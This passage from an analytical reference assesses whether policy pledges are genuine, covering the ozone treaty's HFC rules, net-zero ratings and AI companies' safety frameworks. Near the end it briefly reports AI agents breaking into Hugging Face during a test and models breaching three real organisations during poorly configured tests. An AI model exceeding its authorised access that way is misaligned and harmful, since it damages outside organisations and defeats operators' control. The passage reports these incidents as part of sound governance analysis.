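Meeting the first targets is weaker evidence of commitment than it sounds. For most developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of an older HCFC baseline, which negotiators added so that countries could move from HCFCs to HFCs. A country whose HFC use averaged 100 units and whose HCFC baseline was 60 would have a baseline of 139. The 2024 freeze would let it consume 39 units more than it used on average in the base years. A 10 per cent cut in 2029 would lower the limit to 125, and only the 30 per cent cut in 2035 would bring it below 100, to 97. Governments also agreed on the base years four years in advance, which created the same temptation to raise use for a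 higher baseline that CFC producers faced before 1986.

The vaguest clause concerns HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, which is used to make non-stick coatings and other plastics. HFC-23 is so potent that the protocol counts one tonne as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it, and the amendment requires them to destroy it "to the extent practicable". Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that any action may depend on what those words mean. No body is assigned to define them. The target grade is mixed because the HFC limits are exact but this duty is vague.

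The reported and measured amounts of HFC-23 are far apart. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) sets out the figures for 2024:

| | Tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Generated as a by-product, as reported | 23,809 |
| Emitted as a by-product, as reported | 1,003 |
| Emitted from other known sources, estimated | 500 to 2,500 |
| All known emissions | about 1,500 to 3,500 |
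| Emissions implied by measurements of the air | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

At least 10,000 tonnes a year are therefore unexplained, subject to measurement error. That is equivalent to roughly 155 to 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to the reported figures, factories release about 4 per cent of the gas. If the whole gap came from the same factories, they would be releasing about half. Undeclared production or an unidentified source could also explain the gap, but the Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* found that adding every known source outside HCFC-22 production did not close it in 2023 either.

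From 2015, China and India, which made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, announced programmes to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 production. These should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Emissions rose instead and peaked in 2018 and 2019. They have since fallen by about 3,000 tonnes and levelled off.

The easy-case argument applies less well to HFC-23 than to CFCs. HFC-23 is a waste gas, and burning it costs money and produces nothing to sell, so a factory owner can gain by ignoring the rule. No company stands to profit from a substitute, and the benefit goes to the climate over a long period.

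The parties have adopted a decision on HFC-23 at every annual meeting from 2022 to 2026, each time asking their experts for more information. At the latest meeting, in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, they encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and requested further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also considered new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. They reached no decision on better licensing and data reporting or on measures against illegal trade, even on tools that would be voluntary.

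The reviews get a mixed grade rather than a warning because the parties receive the science every year and can still tighten the HFC schedule by majority vote. They have always agreed without voting, and the threat of a majority vote may have made holdouts settle. According to the Ozone Secretariat, delegates at a preparatory meeting in July 2026 heard that a contested seat on the compliance committee might force the first vote in the protocol's forty years. The grade is no higher because five years of alarming findings on HFC-23 have not changed anyone's obligations, and no deadline requires the parties to decide whether to change them. Verification is also mixed, because scientists know that somebody is emitting the gas but often cannot say who without more monitoring stations.

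An old exemption is also a problem. In 1989 the parties exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and a year later they wrote the exemption into the treaty, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that the use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At that rate the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would recover about seven years late. All five indicators could miss this because the parties are complying with the text, so it is a question for the adequacy test.

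The last grade is for funding. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is unspent money carried over. The total for 2024 to 2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that the new period would require $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported.

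The new total budget is 28 per cent lower than the last one and covers between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimated need. New contributions alone cover between 21 and 29 per cent. Earlier budgets also included carried-over money, so comparing totals is safer.

A defender of the decision could say that a fund with $335 million unspent is not short of cash, and that the panel's estimate is an upper bound on what countries can usefully spend in three years. The campaigners seem to have allowed for this, since according to KT Press the Environmental Investigation Agency asked only for a sum comparable to the previous $965 million. But the panel also expects the fund to need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030 to 2032. If projects that should start now wait for the next budget, that figure will rise, and different ministers will have to provide the money.

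Paying into the Fund is a modest sign of sincerity, as it was in 1990, because a rich country can easily afford it. The grade is mixed rather than a warning because donors are still paying. But they are paying a smaller share of what their own experts say is needed, in a year when the host government also asked them to endorse a non-binding declaration of support for the amendment. Most developing countries must make their first cut in HFCs, of 10 per cent, in 2029, the last year that this money has to cover.

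## Combining the indicators into a judgement

The ozone treaty's latest grades are one "clear" and four "mixed", but an observer deciding whether to rely on the treaty needs a single judgement. Counting the warning signs can mislead, because a count gives every sign the same weight, even those that sincere governments often show, and counts one weakness several times if it produces several signs.

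### How far one sign should move belief

The likelihood ratio of a warning sign is the share of shadow solutions that show it, divided by the share of genuine commitments that show it. Before looking for the sign, an observer has some starting odds that a policy is a shadow solution. On finding it, the observer multiplies:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a policy is as likely to be a shadow solution as a genuine commitment, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. An indicator appears in 70 per cent of shadow solutions and 30 per cent of genuine commitments, so its likelihood ratio is 70/30, or about 2.33. If the policy shows the indicator, the odds that it is a shadow solution rise to about 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 70 per cent. Counting policies gives the same answer. Among 1,000 policies of each kind, 700 shadow solutions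 and 300 genuine commitments show the indicator, so 700 of the 1,000 policies that show it are shadow solutions.

Now suppose the policy has three signs, each with those shares, and the signs are independent. Within either group, a policy with one sign is then no more likely than the rest to have another. All three appear in 343 of the 1,000 shadow solutions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and 27 of the 1,000 genuine commitments. Of the 370 policies with all three, 343 are shadow solutions, or about 93 per cent. But if the signs always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 70 per cent.

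| What the observer finds | Odds of a shadow solution | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One warning | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three fully dependent warnings | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Three independent warnings | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| Three independent warnings and two independent clear grades | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

The last row shows why an assessor should report clear grades as well as warnings. The sign is absent from 30 per cent of shadow solutions and 70 per cent of genuine commitments, so each clear grade multiplies the odds of a shadow solution by 30/70 and cancels one warning. A mixed grade should usually leave the odds roughly unchanged.

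The starting odds matter as much as the warning signs. If only one policy in five were a shadow solution, one warning sign would raise the probability from 20 to 37 per cent, and three independent ones would raise it to 76 per cent. A critic who starts by assuming that most policies are hollow will conclude that they are, so the assessor should state the starting odds.

### Which signs depend on each other

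In practice, signs are partly dependent on one another. Before counting a second sign, an assessor should ask how much more often it appears in shadow solutions than in genuine commitments *among policies that have the first*. Suppose the second sign appears in 90 per cent of the shadow solutions that have the first, and in 80 per cent of the genuine commitments that have the first. The ratio is then only 90/80, so the second sign raises the probability that the policy is a shadow solution from 70 to about 72 per cent.

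Missing enforcement and promises that are easy to make insincerely probably overlap the most, since a penalty for breach is one of the main deterrents to insincere promises. Vague targets can cause both, because an inspector can't report, and a committee can't punish, the breach of a duty that nobody can define. A veto can also produce two indicators if it lets one government block both penalties and tighter limits.

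Backloading looks more independent, because negotiators can set an exact and well-inspected duty for any year. An easy baseline is fairly independent of the inspection indicators, since a target that requires nothing can still have excellent inspectors.

The Vienna Convention's five warning signs in 1985 all came from the fact that it did not require any government to restrict any chemical. Using the invented figures, an assessor who treated the signs as independent would put the probability of a shadow solution at 98.6 per cent, while one who treated them as a single piece of evidence would put it at 70 per cent.

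Without data, a reasonable rule is to count vagueness, missing verification and enforcement, and promises that involve no sacrifice as one piece of evidence, unless the text shows that they have different causes. Backloading and powerless reviews can each count separately if no shared veto or missing duty explains them. Under this rule, the worst possible score in the example is 93 per cent. Assessors can also make the grades depend on each other, because someone who has just given two warnings is more inclined to give a third. Having different people grade different indicators without seeing each other's results helps reduce this.

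### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose the probability of a shadow solution is P. Suspicion is a mistake if the policy is genuine, and this false alarm costs A. Trust is a mistake if the policy is a shadow solution, and this miss costs M. On average, suspicion costs (1 − P) × A and trust costs P × M. Suspicion is therefore the better choice when

P > A / (A + M)

| Cost of a false alarm (A) | Cost of a miss (M) | Be suspicious above |
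|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% |

The threshold for suspicion falls as the stakes rise, and for a catastrophe it can be lower than any probability the indicators can produce. In the example, five independent clear grades would lower the probability of a shadow solution from 50 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. An observer with a threshold of 1 per cent would still be suspicious of an instrument with a perfect score, and so would have no reason to grade it.

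That argument usually overstates M, which should include only the loss that suspicion could prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and distrusting a shadow solution would lead people to take precautions that cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. M is then 20. If a false alarm causes a loss of 5, the threshold is 20 per cent. Setting M to 1,000 would give a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

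A is also easy to understate. Governments accept expensive inspections partly because they want others to believe them. In the signalling example, sincere governments paid 6 to gain 10. If observers distrust everyone and the gain falls to 5, sincere governments will stop paying. When opponents of a sound law propose repeal, they can quote its disappointed supporters. Campaigners who had given up on the ozone talks after Vienna would have been absent when governments negotiated real limits two years later. At the extreme, suspicion could break up an agreement that was preventing the catastrophe. A would then be as large as M, and the threshold would return to 50 per cent.

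The evidence needed to act on a suspicion that a policy is a shadow solution depends on the proposed action. Asking for data or paying for independent monitoring does little harm if the policy turns out to be genuine, so even a small probability that it is a shadow solution justifies these steps. Leaving a treaty requires much stronger evidence, and high stakes are a much weaker reason to leave than to check whether promises are being kept.

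### A rating of net-zero targets

A country with a net-zero target promises that by a set year it will put no more greenhouse gas into the air than it takes out. *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) combines three indicators into one rating of such targets: whether the target is legally binding, whether a credible plan guides its implementation, and whether existing policies would already lower emissions over the next decade. Each target was rated as higher, lower or much lower confidence. The European Union did well on all three indicators and received the top rating. A weakness on any of them meant a lower rating.

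Dunning's *Without fully implementing net-zero pledges, the world will miss climate goals* reports on a sample of 35 net-zero targets, covering every country with more than 0.1 per cent of global emissions. Only twelve were legally binding. About 90 per cent got one of the two weaker ratings, including those of China and the United States. The targets of the European Union, Britain and New Zealand were rated highest. A law was not enough by itself, since Australia had put its target into law and Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) still places it among the laggards.

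Rogelj and his co-authors then estimated how much the world would warm if governments delivered only some of their promises.

| What governments deliver | Median projected warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Also the higher-confidence targets | 2.4°C |
| Also the lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| Also the much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| All of these and the pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C (peak) |

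The targets with the top rating reduce warming by 0.2°C, and the doubtful ones would reduce it by another 0.5°C. For a city planning flood defences, trusting a promise that fails costs more than building a wall slightly too high, so under the threshold rule the city should plan for 2.4°C or more.

The rating measures the chance of delivery, not sincerity or depth. Rogelj and colleagues say that targets naturally come before the policies to meet them, and that promising what would happen anyway adds no ambition. A government that has just adopted a difficult target in good faith may therefore get a poor rating, while a country whose emissions are falling for other reasons passes one of the three questions without any new effort.

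Later events have supported the weak ratings more than the strong ones. By October 2025 the United States no longer had a national net-zero target, according to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT net zero target evaluations* (2025). But New Zealand, which had the top rating, also weakened its target. A law passed by cross-party agreement in 2019 required the country to cut methane from farming by 24 to 47 per cent from 2017 levels by 2050, according to Renwick's *A ‘lack of ambition’ over livestock emissions targets* (2025). In December 2025 the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* lowered that range to 14 to 24 per cent, according to RMLA's *New methane target set in Parliament*, so the old minimum is now the maximum. A country that cuts methane by 14 per cent instead of 24 emits about 13 per cent more of it. The amendment also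 removed a requirement to keep the country's emissions trading scheme in line with its pledges under the Paris Agreement.

Only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, according to the United Nations' *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). They are China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Britain and the European Union are not among them, despite their top ratings for net zero. This doesn't refute the ratings, because the 2030 pledges are separate promises, and some of those pledges may be easy to keep. India's target, for example, limits emissions relative to the size of its economy. If an economy doubles while its emissions per unit of output fall by a third, total emissions still rise by a third.

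Other raters have reached equally gloomy results. Climate Action Tracker grades the scope, structure and transparency of targets on ten elements, and in October 2025 it rated six of 41 countries "acceptable". NewClimate Institute's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that 7 per cent of companies, 6.5 per cent of regions and 4 per cent of cities had targets that met its criteria for robustness. These results do not independently confirm the 2023 study, because three of its researchers worked at the NewClimate Institute, which also helps to run the Tracker. *Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery* points out that there is also no standard method for others to adopt.

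### Why nobody knows the real ratios

Nobody can check the net-zero ratings against outcomes yet, because most of the targets fall due around the middle of the century. The cases that illustrate the five indicators in this reference, such as the Soviet weapons programme and the Gujarat audits, can't properly test them either. All of these cases were famous before anyone graded them, and an author who knows how a case ended can easily find a clause that seems to predict it. The cases can show how an indicator works, but not how often it appears in shadow solutions compared with genuine commitments.

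The Montreal Protocol doesn't provide an error rate either, because it is a single success. A warning sign that appeared in 70 per cent of genuine commitments would be a poor one, but there would still be a 30 per cent chance that any one genuine commitment lacked it.

A proper estimate would need many instruments, graded by people who didn't know the results. Suppose researchers graded 20 shadow solutions and 20 genuine commitments, and found the sign in 14 of the shadow solutions and 6 of the commitments, the same shares as in the example. The 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 46 to 88 per cent for the shadow solutions and 12 to 54 per cent for the commitments. These intervals overlap, so the true ratio might be close to 1.

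The researchers would also have to sort the 40 instruments into the two groups without using the signs. They could sort them by results, but a sincere policy may fail through bad luck, and a hollow one may succeed because a technology became cheap. The comparison of treaties, which is the broadest evidence on any of the five signs, linked enforcement with better results but did not assess whether the governments behind the treaties were sincere.

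Evidence of whether ordinary policies work can accumulate over time. The 2026 United Nations report drew on more than 220 policy evaluations and found that electricity-sector policies had cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with what would have happened without them, according to the Mail & Guardian. Policies against dangers that could end humanity, such as an engineered pandemic, can't be evaluated this way, because nobody will be able to learn from the catastrophe if it comes, and uneventful years reveal very little. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year under a useless policy and 0.5 per cent under a good one. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4 per cent under the useless policy and 95.1 per cent under the good one. The ratio is about 1.05, so ten uneventful years would raise an observer's confidence that the policy is good from 50 per cent to 51.

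### Instruments written to score well

Governments can also game published indicators. One that wants only the credit for acting can add an interim target of 1 per cent, appoint a friendly inspector, or write in a fine that needs unanimous approval, and each of these removes a warning sign on a quick reading.

In the invented example, suppose drafters learn to hide the sign in half of the shadow solutions that used to show it. The sign now appears in 35 per cent of shadow solutions and still in 30 per cent of genuine commitments, so finding it raises the probability of a shadow solution only from 50 to 54 per cent. A clear grade becomes even less informative, lowering the probability from 50 to 48 per cent, where it used to lower it to 30.

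The best protection is to rely on features that are hard to fake. A government can easily promise an inspection, but if it admits inspectors it didn't choose and pays the fines they trigger, it has accepted a real constraint, whatever its motives. Past conduct is therefore better evidence than text. Evidence from outside the instrument also helps. *Global implications of uncertainty in China’s climate policy delivery* describes Peterson and van Asselt's scheme for rating climate pledges. Two of its five indicators are opposition from interest groups and the capacity of a country's institutions, neither of which a drafter can change by adding a clause.

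Scores can also improve without gaming or real progress. The gap between countries' climate pledges and their current policies appeared to narrow in the 2026 United Nations report. This was largely because the United States had left the Paris Agreement, so the analysts removed its pledge, which was one of the largest broken promises. An assessor who compares scores over time should keep the list of parties fixed.

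### The adequacy test

The adequacy test covers an instrument's aim, which the five indicators do not. The assessor assumes that every party complies fully until the last deadline, then estimates the harm that would remain and compares it with what leaders said they would prevent. The remaining harm may come from countries that didn't join, activities the text leaves out, or the years after it expires.

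American air pollution law of the 1970s was a strong rule aimed at the wrong problem. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the federal government set binding limits on the concentration of sulphur dioxide in outdoor air, with deadlines within a few years. Monitors measured the air, and plants that broke the rules could be fined. Some power companies complied by building taller chimneys, which spread the gas so widely that nearby monitors recorded less of it. The sulphur came down as acid rain on lakes and forests far downwind. The rule was a genuine commitment to reducing local smoke, since people near the plants did breathe cleaner air, but it would have been a shadow solution to acid rain however strictly it was enforced. Congress restricted the use of tall chimneys for compliance in 1977, and in 1990 it capped the total amount of sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit.

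Net-zero targets can fail the same test. Climate Action Tracker estimates that Australia, Chile, New Zealand, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam would each still emit more than 30 per cent of their 2019 emissions after meeting their targets. Governments plan to offset most of the remainder with forests, which can burn, or leave some of it out of the target. The world's combined promises also fall short of the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, however sincere each government is. According to the 2026 United Nations report, warming would still reach about 2.1°C if every country met all its pledges and net-zero targets.

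The result should stay out of the odds, because a better monitor would have done nothing for the lakes downwind.

The test should take account of what a review can change. The 1987 ozone limits would have failed it, but the review clause let the parties tighten them within three years. When a danger is new and poorly understood, it may be that nobody knows what would be enough. The assessor should then record the answer as unknown and examine most closely whether the instrument can be tightened over the objections of the parties it burdens.

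## AI companies' pledges and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their published policies focus mainly on the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, accelerate AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it, or act against its operators' wishes.

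Since 2023, AI companies have made joint pledges, usually alongside a government, and published their own safety frameworks. A safety framework lists levels of capability and what the company will do when a model reaches each one. For example, if a model could guide a science graduate through making a pathogen, the company might have to show that it can block such requests and stop thieves from copying the model. If the company can't do both, it must restrict the model or stop training. Some governments now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the grades below cover only the companies' voluntary promises.

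### What the companies promised

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more signed later.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed his company to admitting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text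 at length.

The next table gives the central promise of each instrument. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic's from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Instrument | Central promise |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming of models", meaning deliberate attempts to make them misbehave |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
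| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No deployment of a model at the "High" level until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | General release of a model past a threshold only after a company body accepts the case that it is safe |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two competitive situations |
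| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Outside evaluators will work inside the company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | "robust internal controls" and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" |

### The grades

| Instrument | Burdens on successors | Vague or easy targets | Verification and enforcement | Promises that cost nothing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | Clear | Mixed | Warning | Warning | Warning |
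| Seoul 2024 | Mixed | Mixed | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| OpenAI | Mixed | Mixed | Warning | Mixed | Warning |
| Google DeepMind | Mixed | Mixed | Warning | Mixed | Warning |
| Anthropic | Mixed | Mixed | Warning | Mixed | Warning |
| Embedded evaluators | Clear | Mixed | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| White House accord | Clear | Mixed | Warning | Warning | Warning |

**Timing.** The frameworks' strictest requirements take effect when a model reaches a certain capability level, instead of on a set date. This is a reasonable basis for delay, because a weak model doesn't need the safeguards of a dangerous one. But a company's board can cancel a requirement before any model triggers it, so the frameworks get a mixed grade on timing.

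Some targets are exact enough for anyone to check, such as Anthropic's duty to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The most important duties are harder to judge. Two informed observers with the same test results could disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, and OpenAI's own leaders make that judgment.

**Verification.** Company staff test the models, decide whether the results cross a threshold, and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy goes furthest towards outside checks, but it requires an external review only when a risk report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the published version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit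 Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. Of these instruments, this comes closest to a check that managers can't refuse, but it still gets a warning because the Trust is part of the company's own governance and the review can be private. A yearly outside audit checks only whether the company followed its procedures, much like the management certificates that replaced self-reporting in the chemical industry.

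**Cost.** A company could sign any of the joint pledges without giving anything up. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that the 2023 agreements carried no penalty for failing to follow through. The frameworks score slightly better on this indicator because the companies have since spent money on them, for instance on filters that block questions about biological weapons and sometimes annoy legitimate customers.

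**Reviews.** Each company revises its own framework, and an alarming finding can lead it to loosen a duty as easily as to tighten one.

The embedded-evaluator pledge could earn a better grade on verification once evaluators are at work and free to publish. An announcement is not enough.

Most of the warnings arise because the company writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it. Since they share this cause, the counting rule for dependent signs counts them as one piece of evidence. With the invented figures used to illustrate that rule, an assessor who began by giving a company's framework a 50 per cent chance of being a shadow solution would raise it to 70 per cent. For the accord, the clear grade on timing cancels the warning and leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. The texts alone are therefore weak evidence, and what companies have done since signing deserves more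 weight.

### Did companies keep the earlier promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit for conduct that each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, which implies that the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

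Because the study relies on public disclosure, it gives a zero to a company that keeps its excellent security secret and a high score to one that publishes a good policy but ignores it. Some signatories, such as Adobe, were not building frontier models, so parts of the pledge mattered less to them. The study also can't measure depth, meaning how much the pledge changed what companies did. Several were already testing their models with outside experts before July 2023 and would have earned points for continuing.

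For the Seoul commitments, the simplest check is whether a framework exists. Twenty companies eventually signed, and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found twelve frameworks to assess. It scored each on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify the capability at which it would pause development.

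These scores rate the documents and don't show whether anybody followed them. The standard is also demanding, because industries with long accident records can set numerical limits that AI companies may not yet be able to calculate. But it is fair to criticize the lack of pause thresholds. Companies were asked in the Seoul text to define when a risk would be intolerable, and a promise to stop at that point means little until they do.

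### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A later edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was more specific. It named a set of protections, ASL-3, meant to prevent misuse and keep criminals from stealing a model. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed these protections, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If quicker fixes failed, the company would also withdraw a released model or delete its weights, though it expected this to be rare.

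Anthropic replaced that duty in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, the company writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The table compares the May 2025 and July 2026 versions.

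| Situation, if safeguards are not ready | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements and acknowledges the risk | No duty to delay |
| The evidence about rivals is unclear | Pause | No duty to delay |

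The duties in the last column apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" pausing.

The second row will seldom apply, because a single careless or secretive company can remove the duty. If Anthropic has three close rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of having safeguards strong and visible enough to satisfy it, all three will qualify 51 per cent of the time. With five rivals, the figure falls to 33 per cent.

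In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so crossing a threshold had not prompted the wider action that the company hoped for.
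- The highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The company had also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

The original policy changed Anthropic's conduct. The company activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and says it developed better filters to comply. That same month, it narrowed the standard in version 2.2 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. These reasons are plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have accepted them without a deadline.

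The company has also changed its thresholds since February. Under Version 3.0, a model met the weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Since May 2026, it has had to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would need to make weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. The test now requires more capability from the model but covers less destructive weapons. The company revised its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July, and says in the July edition that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI could do most of the research without meeting the threshold if overall progress were only steady.

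Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. An insider who had pressed for the change argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Version 2.2 had a footnote allowing lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. A critic replied in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy read as unconditional and that the move to a conditional one was "massive". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also read the old text as a commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

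Anthropic changed the rule through its ordinary amendment procedure rather than relying on the footnote. Under that procedure, the chief executive and a designated officer propose an amendment and the board approves it. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the race it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen". As the theory of time inconsistency predicts, the company kept the duty while it was easy to meet and removed it before reaching the levels at which it would have become burdensome.

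The revision weakened the commitment, but it may also have made the policy less of a shadow solution, because the company no longer presents its own plans as a full answer. It now publishes the measures it thinks would be adequate, concedes that its own plans may fall short, and must report the gap. If managers rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Admitting that one company can't solve the problem gives governments a reason to act, which an empty promise would not.

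### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework sets two levels of cyberattack capability. A model at the lower level, High, would remove existing obstacles to attacks. A model at the Critical level could, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

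Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first test of this. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had concluded the previous night that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". The assessment was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI tightened security around the model without waiting for a final one. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

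On 18 August OpenAI said it was adding monitoring and rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, the company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group gets the full capability.

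OpenAI acted on a suspicion, published it within a day and restricted a valuable product, which is more than a company that ignored its own rules would have done. It is harder to say whether OpenAI met the requirement. The duty to halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, so the company could satisfy the duty by writing a standard and then judging that Astra met it. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the first release. That may have been enough, since some of the new controls were already under way, but OpenAI was revising the rule while applying it. An outsider can't tell from the dates whether the safeguards met the 2025 standard or a newer one.

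The framework's own effect is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's stronger safeguards to Astra's test results and to an attack in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls after such an incident even if it had never published a threshold.

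### Pauses after incidents

AI companies gave up time and revenue on several occasions in 2026, which they had seldom done publicly before. An assessor has to judge whether a purely self-interested company would have done the same.

| What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|
| August: OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and held back its largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results |
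| August: Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests |
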